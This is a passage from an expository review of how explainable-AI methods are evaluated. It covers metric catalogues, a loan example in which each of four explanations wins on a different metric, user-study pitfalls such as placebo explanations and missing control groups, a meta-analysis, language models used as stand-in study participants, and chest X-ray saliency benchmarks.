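| | Composition | The format and wording are clear |
| | Confidence | It includes how certain the model or the explanation is |
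| User | Context | It meets this reader's needs |
| | Coherence | It fits what the reader already knows or believes |
| | Controllability | The reader can question or adjust it |

They found 29 ways to measure these properties without a user study, but only one main method each for composition and confidence. Only two papers in their sample explicitly evaluated confidence information.

Dembinsky and colleagues catalogued the metrics themselves. They searched three databases up to January 2025 and then followed references from paper to paper, which produced most of the final sample. Of 866 papers they read in full, they kept the 362 that introduced a metric or a new version of one, and they merged these metrics into 41 groups. They sorted the groups by seven desiderata: parsimony (size), plausibility, coverage (whether every case gets an explanation), fidelity, continuity, consistency and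 efficiency. They also distinguished five levels of dependence on the model and data:

| Level | What the metric requires | Groups | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Only the explanation and the input | 13 | Number of features |
| II | The model's outputs or activations | 13 | Agreement between a surrogate tree and the model |
| III | Altered inputs | 7 | Deletion, stability |
| IV | An altered or retrained model | 6 | Randomised weights, ROAR |
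| V | Special data or a model with a known answer | 2 | Overlap with an expert's outline |

A bank that wants to check an explanation of a single refusal can use Levels I to III. Levels IV and V require a different model or specially prepared data, so they mostly evaluate an explanation method in general.

Faithfulness has the most groups, with 18 that target it directly and 3 that do so partly. Plausibility has 12, coverage and consistency have 2 each, and efficiency has 1. Feature attributions have 25 applicable groups, but for natural-language explanations the literature directly supports only 2: comparing the text with a reference, and checking whether similar inputs get similar texts. Dembinsky and colleagues think another 15 could be adapted, but nobody had shown that they work.

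Their search ended before most of the planted-hint tests and other recent work on text. For example, *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) uses three automatic metrics for explanations of answers about images. The first uses another AI model to check each visual claim against the image. The second measures how much better the explanation supports the chosen answer than the alternatives, and the third counts the relevant objects it mentions. None of them tests how the model reached its answer. In interviews with nine AI researchers and practitioners, Hossain and colleagues heard that such scores are hard to interpret and verify.

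Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics have a threshold for a "good" explanation, so an IoU of 0.44 or an entropy of 1.53 means little on its own. They suggest comparing each score with that of a random or deliberately naive explanation.

The two catalogues differ on whether models that behave alike should have the same explanation. Nauta and colleagues' definition of consistency requires this of methods that observe only inputs and outputs. Dembinsky and colleagues reject it as a general rule because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways. For example, one bank might score applicants by income and another by rent. If rent follows income exactly, the banks will make identical decisions about every real applicant, but faithful explanations of their models should still differ. One test that Nauta and colleagues list compares explanations of a network trained from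 several random starting points, and it would penalise a method for reporting any real difference between the resulting models.

### Choosing a metric chooses a winner

Suppose the bank considers four ways to explain refusals under the original loan formula:

- **SHAP** gives the applicant −20 for income, −15 for debt and −10 for years in the job.
- **Top reason** shows only the largest SHAP value, in this case −20 for income.
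- **Standard notice** gives every refused applicant −15 for each feature.
- **Expert style** divides the gap to the average applicant equally between debt and years in the job, the two features that the loan officer considers important. This applicant gets −22.5 for each.

We can measure stability by comparing the applicant with someone whose income is 33 instead of 30. This second person scores 16 and doesn't get the loan either. Their SHAP values are −14, −15 and −10, so their top reason is debt.

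| Explanation | Total error in the scores | Features shown | Change per unit of income | Overlap with the officer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | **0** | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Top reason | 25 | **1** | 11.7 | 0 |
| Standard notice | 10 | 3 | **0** | 0.67 |
| Expert style | 40 | 2 | 2 | **1** |

The error is the total difference between the scores shown and the effect of replacing each feature with its average. Overlap is IoU applied to lists of features, and bold marks the best result in each column. Each explanation is best on one metric, so the bank could justify any of them by reporting only that metric.

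Combining the metrics doesn't necessarily help. If the bank ranks the four explanations in each column and averages the ranks, the standard notice comes first with 2.25, although it is identical for every refused applicant. SHAP and the expert style tie for second with 2.375. Dembinsky and colleagues report that researchers have proposed various composite scores but have not agreed on how to combine metrics. They recommend putting faithfulness first, which would lead the bank to choose SHAP.

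Real comparisons have the same difficulty. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* cites the LATEC benchmark, which tested 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics in 7,560 combinations and found that conflicting metrics made the rankings unreliable. Two versions of the same metric can also differ. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) compared standard metrics with its own rank-based versions on three credit datasets. The correlation between the two versions of the complexity metric ranged from 0.56 to 0.78.

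A good score also means less when the method was designed to achieve it. For counterfactual methods that search for the smallest change, a good proximity score mainly shows that the search worked.

### Toolkits and evaluation cards

Software toolkits make it easy to calculate many metrics at once. Quantus offers more than 35, including measures of faithfulness, robustness, complexity and overlap with a known region. OpenXAI focuses on the faithfulness and stability of feature attributions. With these toolkits, researchers don't have to program each metric themselves, which removes one source of differences between studies. They still have to choose the metric and its settings, and results from Quantus are highly sensitive to both.

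The evaluation card that Gipiškis and Kurasova propose for new metrics resembles the "model cards" that developers publish with AI models. It has twelve fields in four sections, which address five failings that they found in their review of surveys:

| Section | What the authors must state | Failing it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The metric's name, the property it measures, and whether it involves no people, lay people or domain experts | Papers don't state which property a metric measures |
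| Scope and context | The type of model and data, whether explanations are local or global, and all assumptions | Papers report scores without the conditions under which they are valid |
| Implementation and validation | Whether code exists, how the metric was tested, how a method could game it, and when it fails | Few metrics come with sensitivity tests, and many have no code |
| Relationships and limitations | Related metrics, what to do when they conflict, and when not to use this one | Papers rarely acknowledge or interpret conflicts |

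The gaming field for the entropy metric could describe the faulty method that assigns all 45 points to income, and the known failures for IoU would include the husky classifier. Readers could then see at once that neither score is evidence of faithfulness.

The template needs at least one more field, to record whether a higher or lower score is better. The sample card, for the area under the deletion curve, presents a high score as good, but when the curve plots the model's confidence in its prediction, a good explanation produces a small area. The template also has no field for what score would count as good.

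## Studies with people: what is measured and what has been found

Metrics can measure how faithful, stable and short an explanation is, but it takes an experiment with people to find out whether the explanation helps a loan officer make better decisions. The result depends heavily on what the researchers measure and compare.

### What researchers measure

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, sorted 97 papers with user studies by what they measured. Five outcomes are especially easy to confuse:

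- **Satisfaction** is how much people like the explanation or the system. Participants usually rate their agreement with a few statements on a scale from 1 to 7.
- **Trust** is how far people count on the system being right. Researchers either ask about it or infer it from behaviour, such as how often someone follows the advice.
- **Understanding** is whether people know how the model behaves. A common test is forward simulation, and a model whose outputs people can predict has high simulatability.
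- **Task accuracy** is how often people make the right decision, such as lending to someone who then repays.
- **Appropriate reliance** means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

*On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 user studies published up to 2023. Few used validated questionnaires, meaning ones that earlier research had checked to confirm they measure what they are meant to. Only 4 of 28 questionnaires about trust were at least partly validated, and only 5 of 18 about understandability were validated. Understandability means how easy people find the system to understand, so a study can report an improvement without testing whether participants understood the system.

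*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which explanations of single predictions gave people an illusion of understanding. Participants rated their own understanding lower after taking a test.

*CoAX* (2026) tests understanding directly. In its first study, participants predicted a model's output without an explanation, then predicted it again with one, in sessions of ten cases. This allows each person's two predictions to be compared, although a second attempt might improve the answer even without an explanation.

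A person can also predict a model accurately and still make bad decisions. If the bank's formula refuses people who would have repaid, an officer who has learned it perfectly will predict those refusals and may repeat the mistakes. According to Shymanski and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues argue that neither opinions nor tests of understanding predict well how a person and an AI will perform together.

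### More trust without better decisions

Suppose loan officers decide on 100 applications with advice from an AI that is right about 80 of them. One group sees only the advice, and two other groups also see an explanation, each of a different kind:

| | Advice alone | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1–7) | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 64 | 70 | 66 |
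| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 12 | 6 | 14 |
| Decisions that agree with the AI | 72 | 84 | 72 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 76 | 80 |

Explanation A raises both trust and agreement, so it would look successful in a study that measured only those. But the officers accept 6 more pieces of right advice and 6 more of wrong advice, so their accuracy stays the same. If they had rejected only 4 pieces of wrong advice, accuracy would have fallen to 74. Explanation B changes neither trust nor agreement but leads to 4 more correct decisions. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, explanations by GPT-4o had an effect like Explanation A's, increasing agreement without clearly improving accuracy.

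Accuracy can mislead too. It depends on three quantities:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Let p be the share of advice that is right, a the share of right advice that people accept, and r the share of wrong advice that they reject. With advice alone, pa + (1 − p)r = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76.

If a persuasive explanation makes officers 10 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong, a rises to 0.9, r drops to 0.5, and accuracy increases to 0.82. Accuracy improves because the officers defer more to an AI that is usually right, not because they are better at telling good advice from bad. If the bank started lending to a new group of customers and the AI were right only 40 per cent of the time, the same explanation would lower accuracy from 0.68 to 0.66. Researchers can detect this increased deference by reporting a and r separately.

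The table also shows that the AI alone would get 80 decisions right, more than officers do when they see its advice without an explanation. Officers who also see explanation B only match the AI.

### Choosing the comparison

To isolate the effect of an explanation, a study needs a group that receives the AI's advice without the explanation. Suppose officers get 65 decisions right with no help, 76 with advice alone and 77 with advice and an explanation. A study that compared only the first and last groups would find a gain of 12 correct decisions, but 11 of those come from the advice.

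Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, shows how often researchers leave out such comparisons. Haag was selecting studies for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, and found 235 reports that covered a relevant type of explanation, described an experiment and measured how well people performed. Haag excluded 82 of them because they had no control group that received either no help or advice alone. Haag had already excluded another 101 reports because they didn't measure performance.

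Researchers must also decide whether each person sees one version or several. Showing everyone several versions, as in *CoAX*, requires fewer participants because differences between people matter less. But people may do better on later versions simply from practice. For this reason, Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several kinds of support.

### Placebo explanations

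A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but adds no information, such as "The bank refused this loan because the application did not meet its criteria." Langer and colleagues introduced the idea in 1978, when they showed that people will accept an uninformative reason for a small inconvenience. If a placebo satisfies people as much as a real explanation does, their satisfaction is not evidence that the content was useful.

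Shymanski and colleagues tested this with 189 people in the United States. Participants chose the age at which imaginary retirees should start drawing Social Security, the state pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best answer. One group saw only that answer, a second also read a placebo explanation, and a third also read an informative one.

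For a person with a long lifespan, the placebo stated that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. The informative version gave the reason, which is that filing later increases the monthly payments. All three groups then completed ten test cases without help. The table gives the average error, in years per choice:

| Group | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
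| Placebo | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Informative explanation | 2.95 | 2.52 |

On the test, the informative group made significantly smaller errors than the placebo group. It also earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than the group without explanations, but its errors were not significantly different from that group's. The placebo group performed about the same as the group without explanations.

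But the placebo and informative groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, partly because two of the three questions asked whether people had enjoyed the agent or working with it. The experiment also taught people a correct rule, so it doesn't show whether explanations help them catch an AI's mistakes.

Shymanski and colleagues review earlier studies of placebo explanations, which had mixed results. Eiband and colleagues found that a placebo raised trust in a recommendation system as much as a real explanation did. Liu found that placebos raised trust when participants thought a human, but not a machine, had written them.

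Even placebo explanations can improve people's accuracy. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Heatmaps from LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so LIME's choice of words may have contributed little. Without the random heatmaps for comparison, a researcher would have credited LIME with the whole gain.

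*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), by the team behind the pension study, argues that new methods need a better baseline than no explanation. A placebo is a stricter test of content, but it should be used alongside the no-explanation baseline, not in place of it. In the pension study, the informative group beat the placebo group by 0.53 years but the group without explanations by only 0.35, because the placebo group did slightly worse than the group without explanations. Comparison with a placebo alone would have made the explanation look more useful than it was.

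### Who takes part, and how many

User studies of explainable AI are scarce (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*), and many have serious weaknesses. In *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies. They found that most fell short on reproducibility, discussion of limitations, comparison with a baseline or the use of placebos. In most, the participants and conditions also bore little resemblance to real users and real conditions of use. Pičulin and colleagues still want the field to rely more on user studies and less on computed metrics, but with higher standards.

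In Mangold and colleagues' review, 31 of the 65 studies recruited only lay people, 18 recruited only experts in the subject and 13 recruited both. Lay people are easy to find online, and they can show whether an explanation is readable. But an explanation may help a loan officer mainly by letting them compare the AI's reasons with their years of experience in lending, which lay people can't do. Shymanski and colleagues also point to evidence that satisfaction ratings are more informative when they come from experts.

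The participants' country may also matter. The pension study recruited only people in the United States, while Tominaga and colleagues asked people in Japan how willing they would be to follow advice after a loan refusal. Attitudes to debt and official advice may differ between countries, so it is risky to assume that either group represents users in general.

A small study can reliably detect only a large effect. Researchers often express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary between people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs roughly 16/d² people in each group. Detecting a difference of 0.5 therefore takes about 64 people per group, which is close to the group size in the pension study, and detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,600.

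### What the experiments show when combined

Haag's meta-analysis combines 33 studies from 27 articles. In all of them, people chose between options, and the outcome was the share of decisions they got right. The effects are in standard deviations:

| AI advice with an explanation, compared with | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
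| Advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If the standard deviation of loan officers' accuracy were 10 percentage points, the first effect would be about 5 points and the second less than 1. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's advice.

The second analysis pools 68 comparisons, with an average of about 113 people each. By the rule above, detecting an effect of 0.09 would take nearly 2,000 people per group, so it is not surprising that individual studies have contradicted one another. Sampling error would explain only about half of the variation between results, but most of the rest came from five unusual results. Without them, the average effect was almost the same, at 0.10.

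Even this small effect may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that its design or reporting had distorted the result. Common problems included too little information about how researchers had assigned people to groups, the removal of participants after assignment, and the lack of an analysis plan written in advance. Compared with advice alone, the effect of explanations was larger in the riskier studies:

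| Risk of bias | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Haag rated only four of the 33 studies as high-risk, so the last figure is based on little data. But when Haag removed these studies, the overall effect dropped to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. In the comparison with no help, by contrast, the low-risk studies found a larger effect (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37), although the difference was not significant.

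The type of explanation made no significant difference either. Compared with advice alone, the effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and only the effect for feature attributions was significant. The types may still differ in usefulness, because the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, which is consistent with a modest benefit or harm.

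Haag suggests that an explanation's usefulness depends on how well it fits the task. Counterfactuals, for example, might help someone learn how a system works but distract someone making quick classifications. Haag's analysis doesn't test this idea, though. Some large effects also don't show in the average, such as the one Cohen and colleagues found for logic questions. The analysis leaves out studies in which people read the explanation only after deciding, as in the pension experiment, and it doesn't cover outcomes such as speed, confidence and long-term learning.

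### How much could an explanation help?

Guo and colleagues propose working out the largest possible gain before judging a result, because a gain of one percentage point is disappointing if 20 were possible but impressive if only two were.

Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants would repay. Someone who knew only this would approve everyone and be right 60 times. If the best possible use of the application data gives 85 correct decisions, the data can add at most 25 correct decisions. Guo and colleagues call this maximum gain the theoretical value of an explanation.

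Officers who see the AI's advice already get 76 right, so an explanation could add at most 9 more, which is the human-complementary value. If an explanation raises their score to 79, its behavioural value is 3, a third of the possible gain.

The maximum is the same for every explanation because explanations add no information to the application and can only help people use what is already there. Hullman had made this argument about feature scores.

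Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments. In the one with fake hotel reviews, the decisions people made without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, which left plenty of room for improvement. All three kinds of explanation helped, including the random heatmaps. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1.

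Guo and colleagues conclude that their method would have predicted the second result. That is plausible, but they already knew the result, so a fair test would require predictions about new experiments. The method also needs cases with known correct answers and, for images or long texts, a way of grouping similar cases so that the maximum isn't too high. People may also know things that the data don't include. An officer might have heard that the applicant's employer is about to close, which would make more correct decisions possible. Guo and colleagues check for this by testing whether people's decisions contain information that the recorded data lack.

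### What people do with an explanation

An explanation can improve a decision only if someone acts on it. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that people often generate explanations and then discard them without meaningful action.

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, studied which actions people want to take. "Actionability" here means anything a user might do in response to an AI system, which is broader than its meaning for counterfactuals. Mansi and colleagues interviewed nine doctors, who imagined using an AI system to choose a drug dose, and five computer science teachers, who imagined using one to place students in courses. Each person looked at a mock-up of the screen and described what they would do.

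The team identified 12 kinds of information that participants would rely on and 60 actions they would take. Some actions involved the system, such as opening a patient's record, some took place outside it, such as phoning a pharmacist, and others were changes of mind.

A developer can use the catalogue to state in advance the purpose of each piece of information. The bank might decide that a large negative score for debt should prompt officers to check whether the recorded debt is correct, then count how often they do. This count would be more informative than asking officers whether they found the explanation useful.

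The catalogue counts changes of mind as actions, which is a weakness. One doctor could think of nothing to do with some information about the model except trust the system more. If greater trust is enough to make an explanation actionable, a placebo explanation that conveys no real information could qualify. The interviews also recorded what 14 people expected to do, not what they did.

### Language models as participants

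To avoid the cost of user studies, some researchers have tried replacing the participants with language models. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, adapted five published studies and had 14 models take part in each. They compared the models' ranking of the explanations with the ranking from the human study, using a correlation of 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse:

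| Study | What participants did | Conditions | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Rated how likely they were to watch a recommended film | 6 | 0.76 |
| Teaching | Learned a rule from explained examples, then made predictions | 3 | 0.71 |
| Reliance | Classified cases, with or without AI advice | 3 | 0.67 |
| Model improvement | Changed training data to make a model more accurate | 3 | 0.57 |
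| Loan advice | Rated their willingness to follow a plan after a refusal | 200 plans | 0.51 |

Scores averaged 0.65 overall and ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. Newer and larger models were not necessarily better stand-ins, since GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 and Claude 4.8 Opus 0.61.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Three conditions can be ordered in only six ways, and a random order correlates positively with the human one half the time. The 14 models' results are also unlikely to be independent, because the models probably learned from much of the same text. The loan figure shows that the models, like the human participants, became less willing as the required change grew, but it doesn't measure whether they agreed with people on individual plans.

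Kenny and colleagues ran a second reliance task, in which participants classified short biographies, but left it out of the main results because the models did so well without help that explanations could improve little. Excluding it was reasonable, but the average therefore omits a known failure.

Kenny and colleagues explain why a model can rank explanations correctly even if its scores are wrong. The order of two explanations stays the same as long as the model's errors on them differ by less than the gap between their human ratings. Suppose people rate explanation A at 5.0 and B at 4.5. If the model overrates A by 0.8 and B by 1.0, it scores them 5.8 and 5.5, and A still ranks first. If it overrates B by 1.4 instead, B scores 5.9 and ranks above A.

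Language models are therefore least reliable when the differences measured in people are small. In the teaching study, for example, people's accuracy ranged only from 59.0 per cent without an explanation to 63.6 per cent with counterfactuals. Haag's results suggest that adding an explanation to advice usually makes little difference too. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to complement user tests, for instance to shortlist methods before trying them on people.

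*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge explanations rather than to perform a task. In the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user, GPT-5.4 rated explanations from SHAP, LIME and three other methods on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. For comparison, 48 people rated explanations of predictions about whether a telephone customer would leave.

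GPT-5.4's average ratings of four explanations on eight qualities had a correlation of 0.69 with the human participants' average ratings (32 pairs). This correlation could be positive because both rated explanations higher for clarity than for actionability, even if they disagreed about which explanation was best. For actionability alone, the correlation was −0.89, so GPT-5.4 ranked the explanations almost in reverse order of the participants' ranking. With only four explanations, that figure and the perfect correlations for simplicity and transparency are very uncertain.

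Even a judge that matched people perfectly would reproduce the weaknesses of human ratings, including their failure to distinguish a placebo from an informative explanation. Ratings are particularly unsuitable for measuring faithfulness. GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME barely correlated with the results of a deletion test (−0.13) but correlated strongly with the stability of the feature rankings (0.75). Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may partly reflect SHAP's generally higher scores on both. The prompt also named the explanation method, so GPT-5.4's ratings may reflect SHAP's reputation.

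## Medicine: heatmaps for images, feature scores for records

Doctors work with scans, test results and written notes, and the format of an explanation usually depends on the type of data. Researchers put heatmaps over scans and feature scores beside patient records. When doctors want reasons in their own terms, some researchers explain predictions with medical concepts or similar cases instead.

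### Which format for which data

Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024. In 305 of them, the explanations were purely post-hoc: 163 of these studies used heatmaps or other visualisations, and 111 used feature scores, in particular SHAP. Only 7 used text and 6 used examples. The balance between Grad-CAM and SHAP varied with the type of scan:

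| Scan | Studies | Grad-CAM | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography (breast X-rays) | 46 | 19 | 3 |
| MRI | 104 | 30 | 22 |
| CT | 139 | 29 | 50 |

Radiomics likely explains why SHAP leads in CT even though the scans are images. In radiomics, software first measures properties of a tumour, such as its shape and texture, and the model receives only those numbers. SHAP can score each measurement, whereas a heatmap would need pixels to colour. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) found SHAP mostly in studies that predicted outcomes, such as whether a cancer would return.

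Patient records suit feature scores for the same reason. Suppose a hospital's model puts a patient's risk of readmission at 18 per cent, against an average of 10. SHAP might attribute 5 of the 8 extra percentage points to recent emergency visits, 4 to a poor kidney test and −1 to the patient's age. A doctor can check each item against the record, and may notice that the kidney test belongs to another patient. The scores don't show what to treat, though. If doctors watch patients with asthma more closely, those patients may recover better from an infection than others, and the model may then score asthma as protective.

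The right explanation also depends on what the model predicts. Pesapane and colleagues describe work by Klanecek and colleagues on models that estimate a woman's future risk of breast cancer. For cancers less than about a year away, the attributions concentrated on small areas that resembled lesions. For cancers more than three years away, they reflected general characteristics of the breast, such as its density. A heatmap with no clear focus would therefore be a warning sign for the near-term cancers but could be faithful for the later ones.

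Radiologists describe breast findings in a standard vocabulary called BI-RADS, and some models explain their outputs in those terms. Others report the shape or margin of a lung nodule as a step toward a diagnosis, or show a similar lesion from the training data. These approaches are still rare. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of medical images. Feature attribution appeared in 37 of them, examples in 11 and concepts in 6.

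### How researchers check medical explanations

Fotopoulos and colleagues found that 193 of their 371 studies validated the explanations in some way and 178 did not. The most common method was expert or user judgement, used in 104 studies. Another 74 combined several methods, 10 used quantitative metrics, and 8 compared the explanations with clinical knowledge. These counts add up to 196 rather than 193 because the categories overlap slightly.

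The figure of 10 understates how often researchers used metrics, because some of the 74 mixed studies also used them. But most of the metrics in the 10 studies measured how well the model predicted rather than how good its explanations were. Very few of the 371 studies can have used a faithfulness test like those described earlier.

Expert ratings mostly measure plausibility, and the choice of cases can inflate them. In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), clinicians rated 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps of chest X-rays at 4.39 out of 5 on average. All 100 came from X-rays that the model classified correctly, so the rating does not show whether heatmaps look less convincing when the model is wrong.

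Other specialties have similar gaps. According to *A Review of Evaluation Approaches for Explainable AI With Applications in Cardiology*, 43 per cent of studies did not assess their explanations, while 37 per cent compared them with published findings, 11 per cent asked clinicians, and 11 per cent used proxies or statistical analysis. Comparing explanations with published findings also tests their plausibility.

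Pesapane and colleagues reviewed 14 mammography studies. Five offered only explanations that looked reasonable, seven measured explanation quality on their own data, and two tested it on data from elsewhere. None examined whether the explanations helped radiologists.

*Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025) looked only at papers that involved medical practitioners and found 42 from 2018 to 2023. Most had ten or fewer participants, 29 reported no statistical test, and none had registered its plan in advance. In 24, the practitioners only gave opinions about the explanations and made no decisions about patients. Only 2 papers set out to compare AI with and without explanations. About half of the papers reported a positive effect, but with so few controls it is hard to know what caused it.

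### A localisation experiment on chest X-rays

If a heatmap is supposed to show a doctor where the disease is, researchers can at least measure how often it does. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, did this with unusual care, and a journal published the final version in 2022. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Train neural networks on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, with labels for each finding but no outlines. For each combination of network design and explanation method, combine 30 networks into one model.
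2. Ask two radiologists to outline ten kinds of finding on a separate set of X-rays. These outlines are the reference.
3. Ask three other radiologists to outline the same findings and mark the most representative point of each. This is the human benchmark.
4. Turn each heatmap into an outline by applying a threshold, and take its hottest pixel as its representative point.
5. Score the heatmaps and the second group of radiologists against the reference, using intersection over union (IoU) and the hit rate, which is their name for the pointing-game score.

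The second group matters because radiologists don't draw identical outlines, so even an expert can't expect a perfect score. The radiologists knew which findings were present, so to keep the comparison fair, Saporta and colleagues used only X-rays on which the model had correctly detected the finding.

They tested seven saliency methods, including integrated gradients and occlusion. Grad-CAM with a network design called DenseNet-121 generally performed best, but its IoU was on average 24.0 per cent lower than the radiologists' in the published version (26.6 per cent in the preprint), and its hit rate was 29.4 per cent lower. The IoU gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2 per cent. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. It did better than the radiologists on two findings by IoU, but on none by hit rate.

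The model detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. But Grad-CAM's IoU for these devices was only 0.163, and its hottest point fell on a device just 35.7 per cent of the time, so a doctor can't use the heatmap to find a tube. These low scores don't show that the model was wrong, because it had correctly detected every device in the comparison.

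It also does not show that the heatmap was unfaithful. The model may recognise a tube from one short section, or from something that usually appears with it, or Grad-CAM may have misrepresented what the model used. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the model or the saliency method is responsible. As with the husky classifier, a researcher could check by covering the highlighted area and the tube in turn.

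Part of the gap also comes from Grad-CAM's coarse grid. If a lesion measures 10 by 10 pixels and the heatmap highlights exactly the one 32-by-32 cell that contains it, the IoU is only 100/1,024, or about 0.10, even though the heatmap found the lesion. IoU and hit-or-miss scoring can also disagree widely. In one published example, a heatmap scored a hit with an IoU of 0.078, while a radiologist's outline of another finding had an IoU of 0.682 even though the marked point missed.

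### The same question at a new hospital

A heatmap that locates findings poorly might still warn a doctor when a prediction is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this idea. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer type of network, on X-rays from a hospital in the United States. They tested both on X-rays from other patients at that hospital, from Stanford, and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the findings the models flagged were false alarms, depending on the model and site.

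Grad-CAM still located findings less accurately than radiologists did. On 520 findings from the Stanford benchmark, its hottest point fell inside the reference outline 57.5 per cent of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1 per cent for the transformer, compared with 88.8 per cent for radiologists. In *XBench*, Luo, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested seven newer image-text models on chest X-rays and found that localisation was much worse for small or diffuse lesions.

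To measure whether a heatmap looked sensible, Chapagai and colleagues divided the share of the heat inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest fills 60 per cent of the image and contains 90 per cent of the heat, the result is 1.5. They then checked how well this number separated correct flags from false alarms, and did the same with the model's confidence. For DenseNet-121, the AUROC scores were:

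| | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Heat inside the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |

At the first two sites, the heatmap was no better than guessing. In Hanoi it was somewhat informative, but less so than the model's confidence. Keeping only the half of DenseNet-121's flags with the highest confidence lowers the share of false alarms there from 56.6 to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the most heat in the chest lowers it only to 50.3 per cent.

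Combining heatmaps with confidence didn't help either. At the training hospital, among flags with similar confidence, those with more heat in the chest were slightly more often wrong, so a combined error detector learned to rate them as more likely to be errors. In Hanoi they were less often wrong, and the combined detector did worse than one that used no heatmaps. Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal came from the different mix of findings at each hospital.

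They also explain why a false alarm can have a sensible heatmap. The model produces a confident false alarm when it detects strong evidence for a disease, and that evidence is in the chest, just as it is in a real case.

However, the measure is lenient, because heat over the wrong lung counts as much as heat over the correct one, and a radiologist would notice the difference. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use the heatmaps. Their results rule out a simple automatic check on whether the model relied on the chest, but an expert might still catch some errors by looking more closely.

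### Doctors with and without explanations

Studies of clinicians come closer to answering that question. At first sight, the results that Ud Din and colleagues collected look encouraging:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety when the AI may be wrong | 6 | 2 |

The row for decisions overstates what explanations contributed. In one of the 23 positive studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three successive conditions. They were 82.5 per cent accurate on their own, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The heatmaps changed some decisions, but 31 per cent of those changes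 were wrong.

More detailed explanations can be harmful. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, 28 clinicians received increasingly detailed explanations, from a confidence score to a map of the tumour's location. They were less accurate with the more detailed explanations than with the AI's prediction alone, and they found the system harder to understand.

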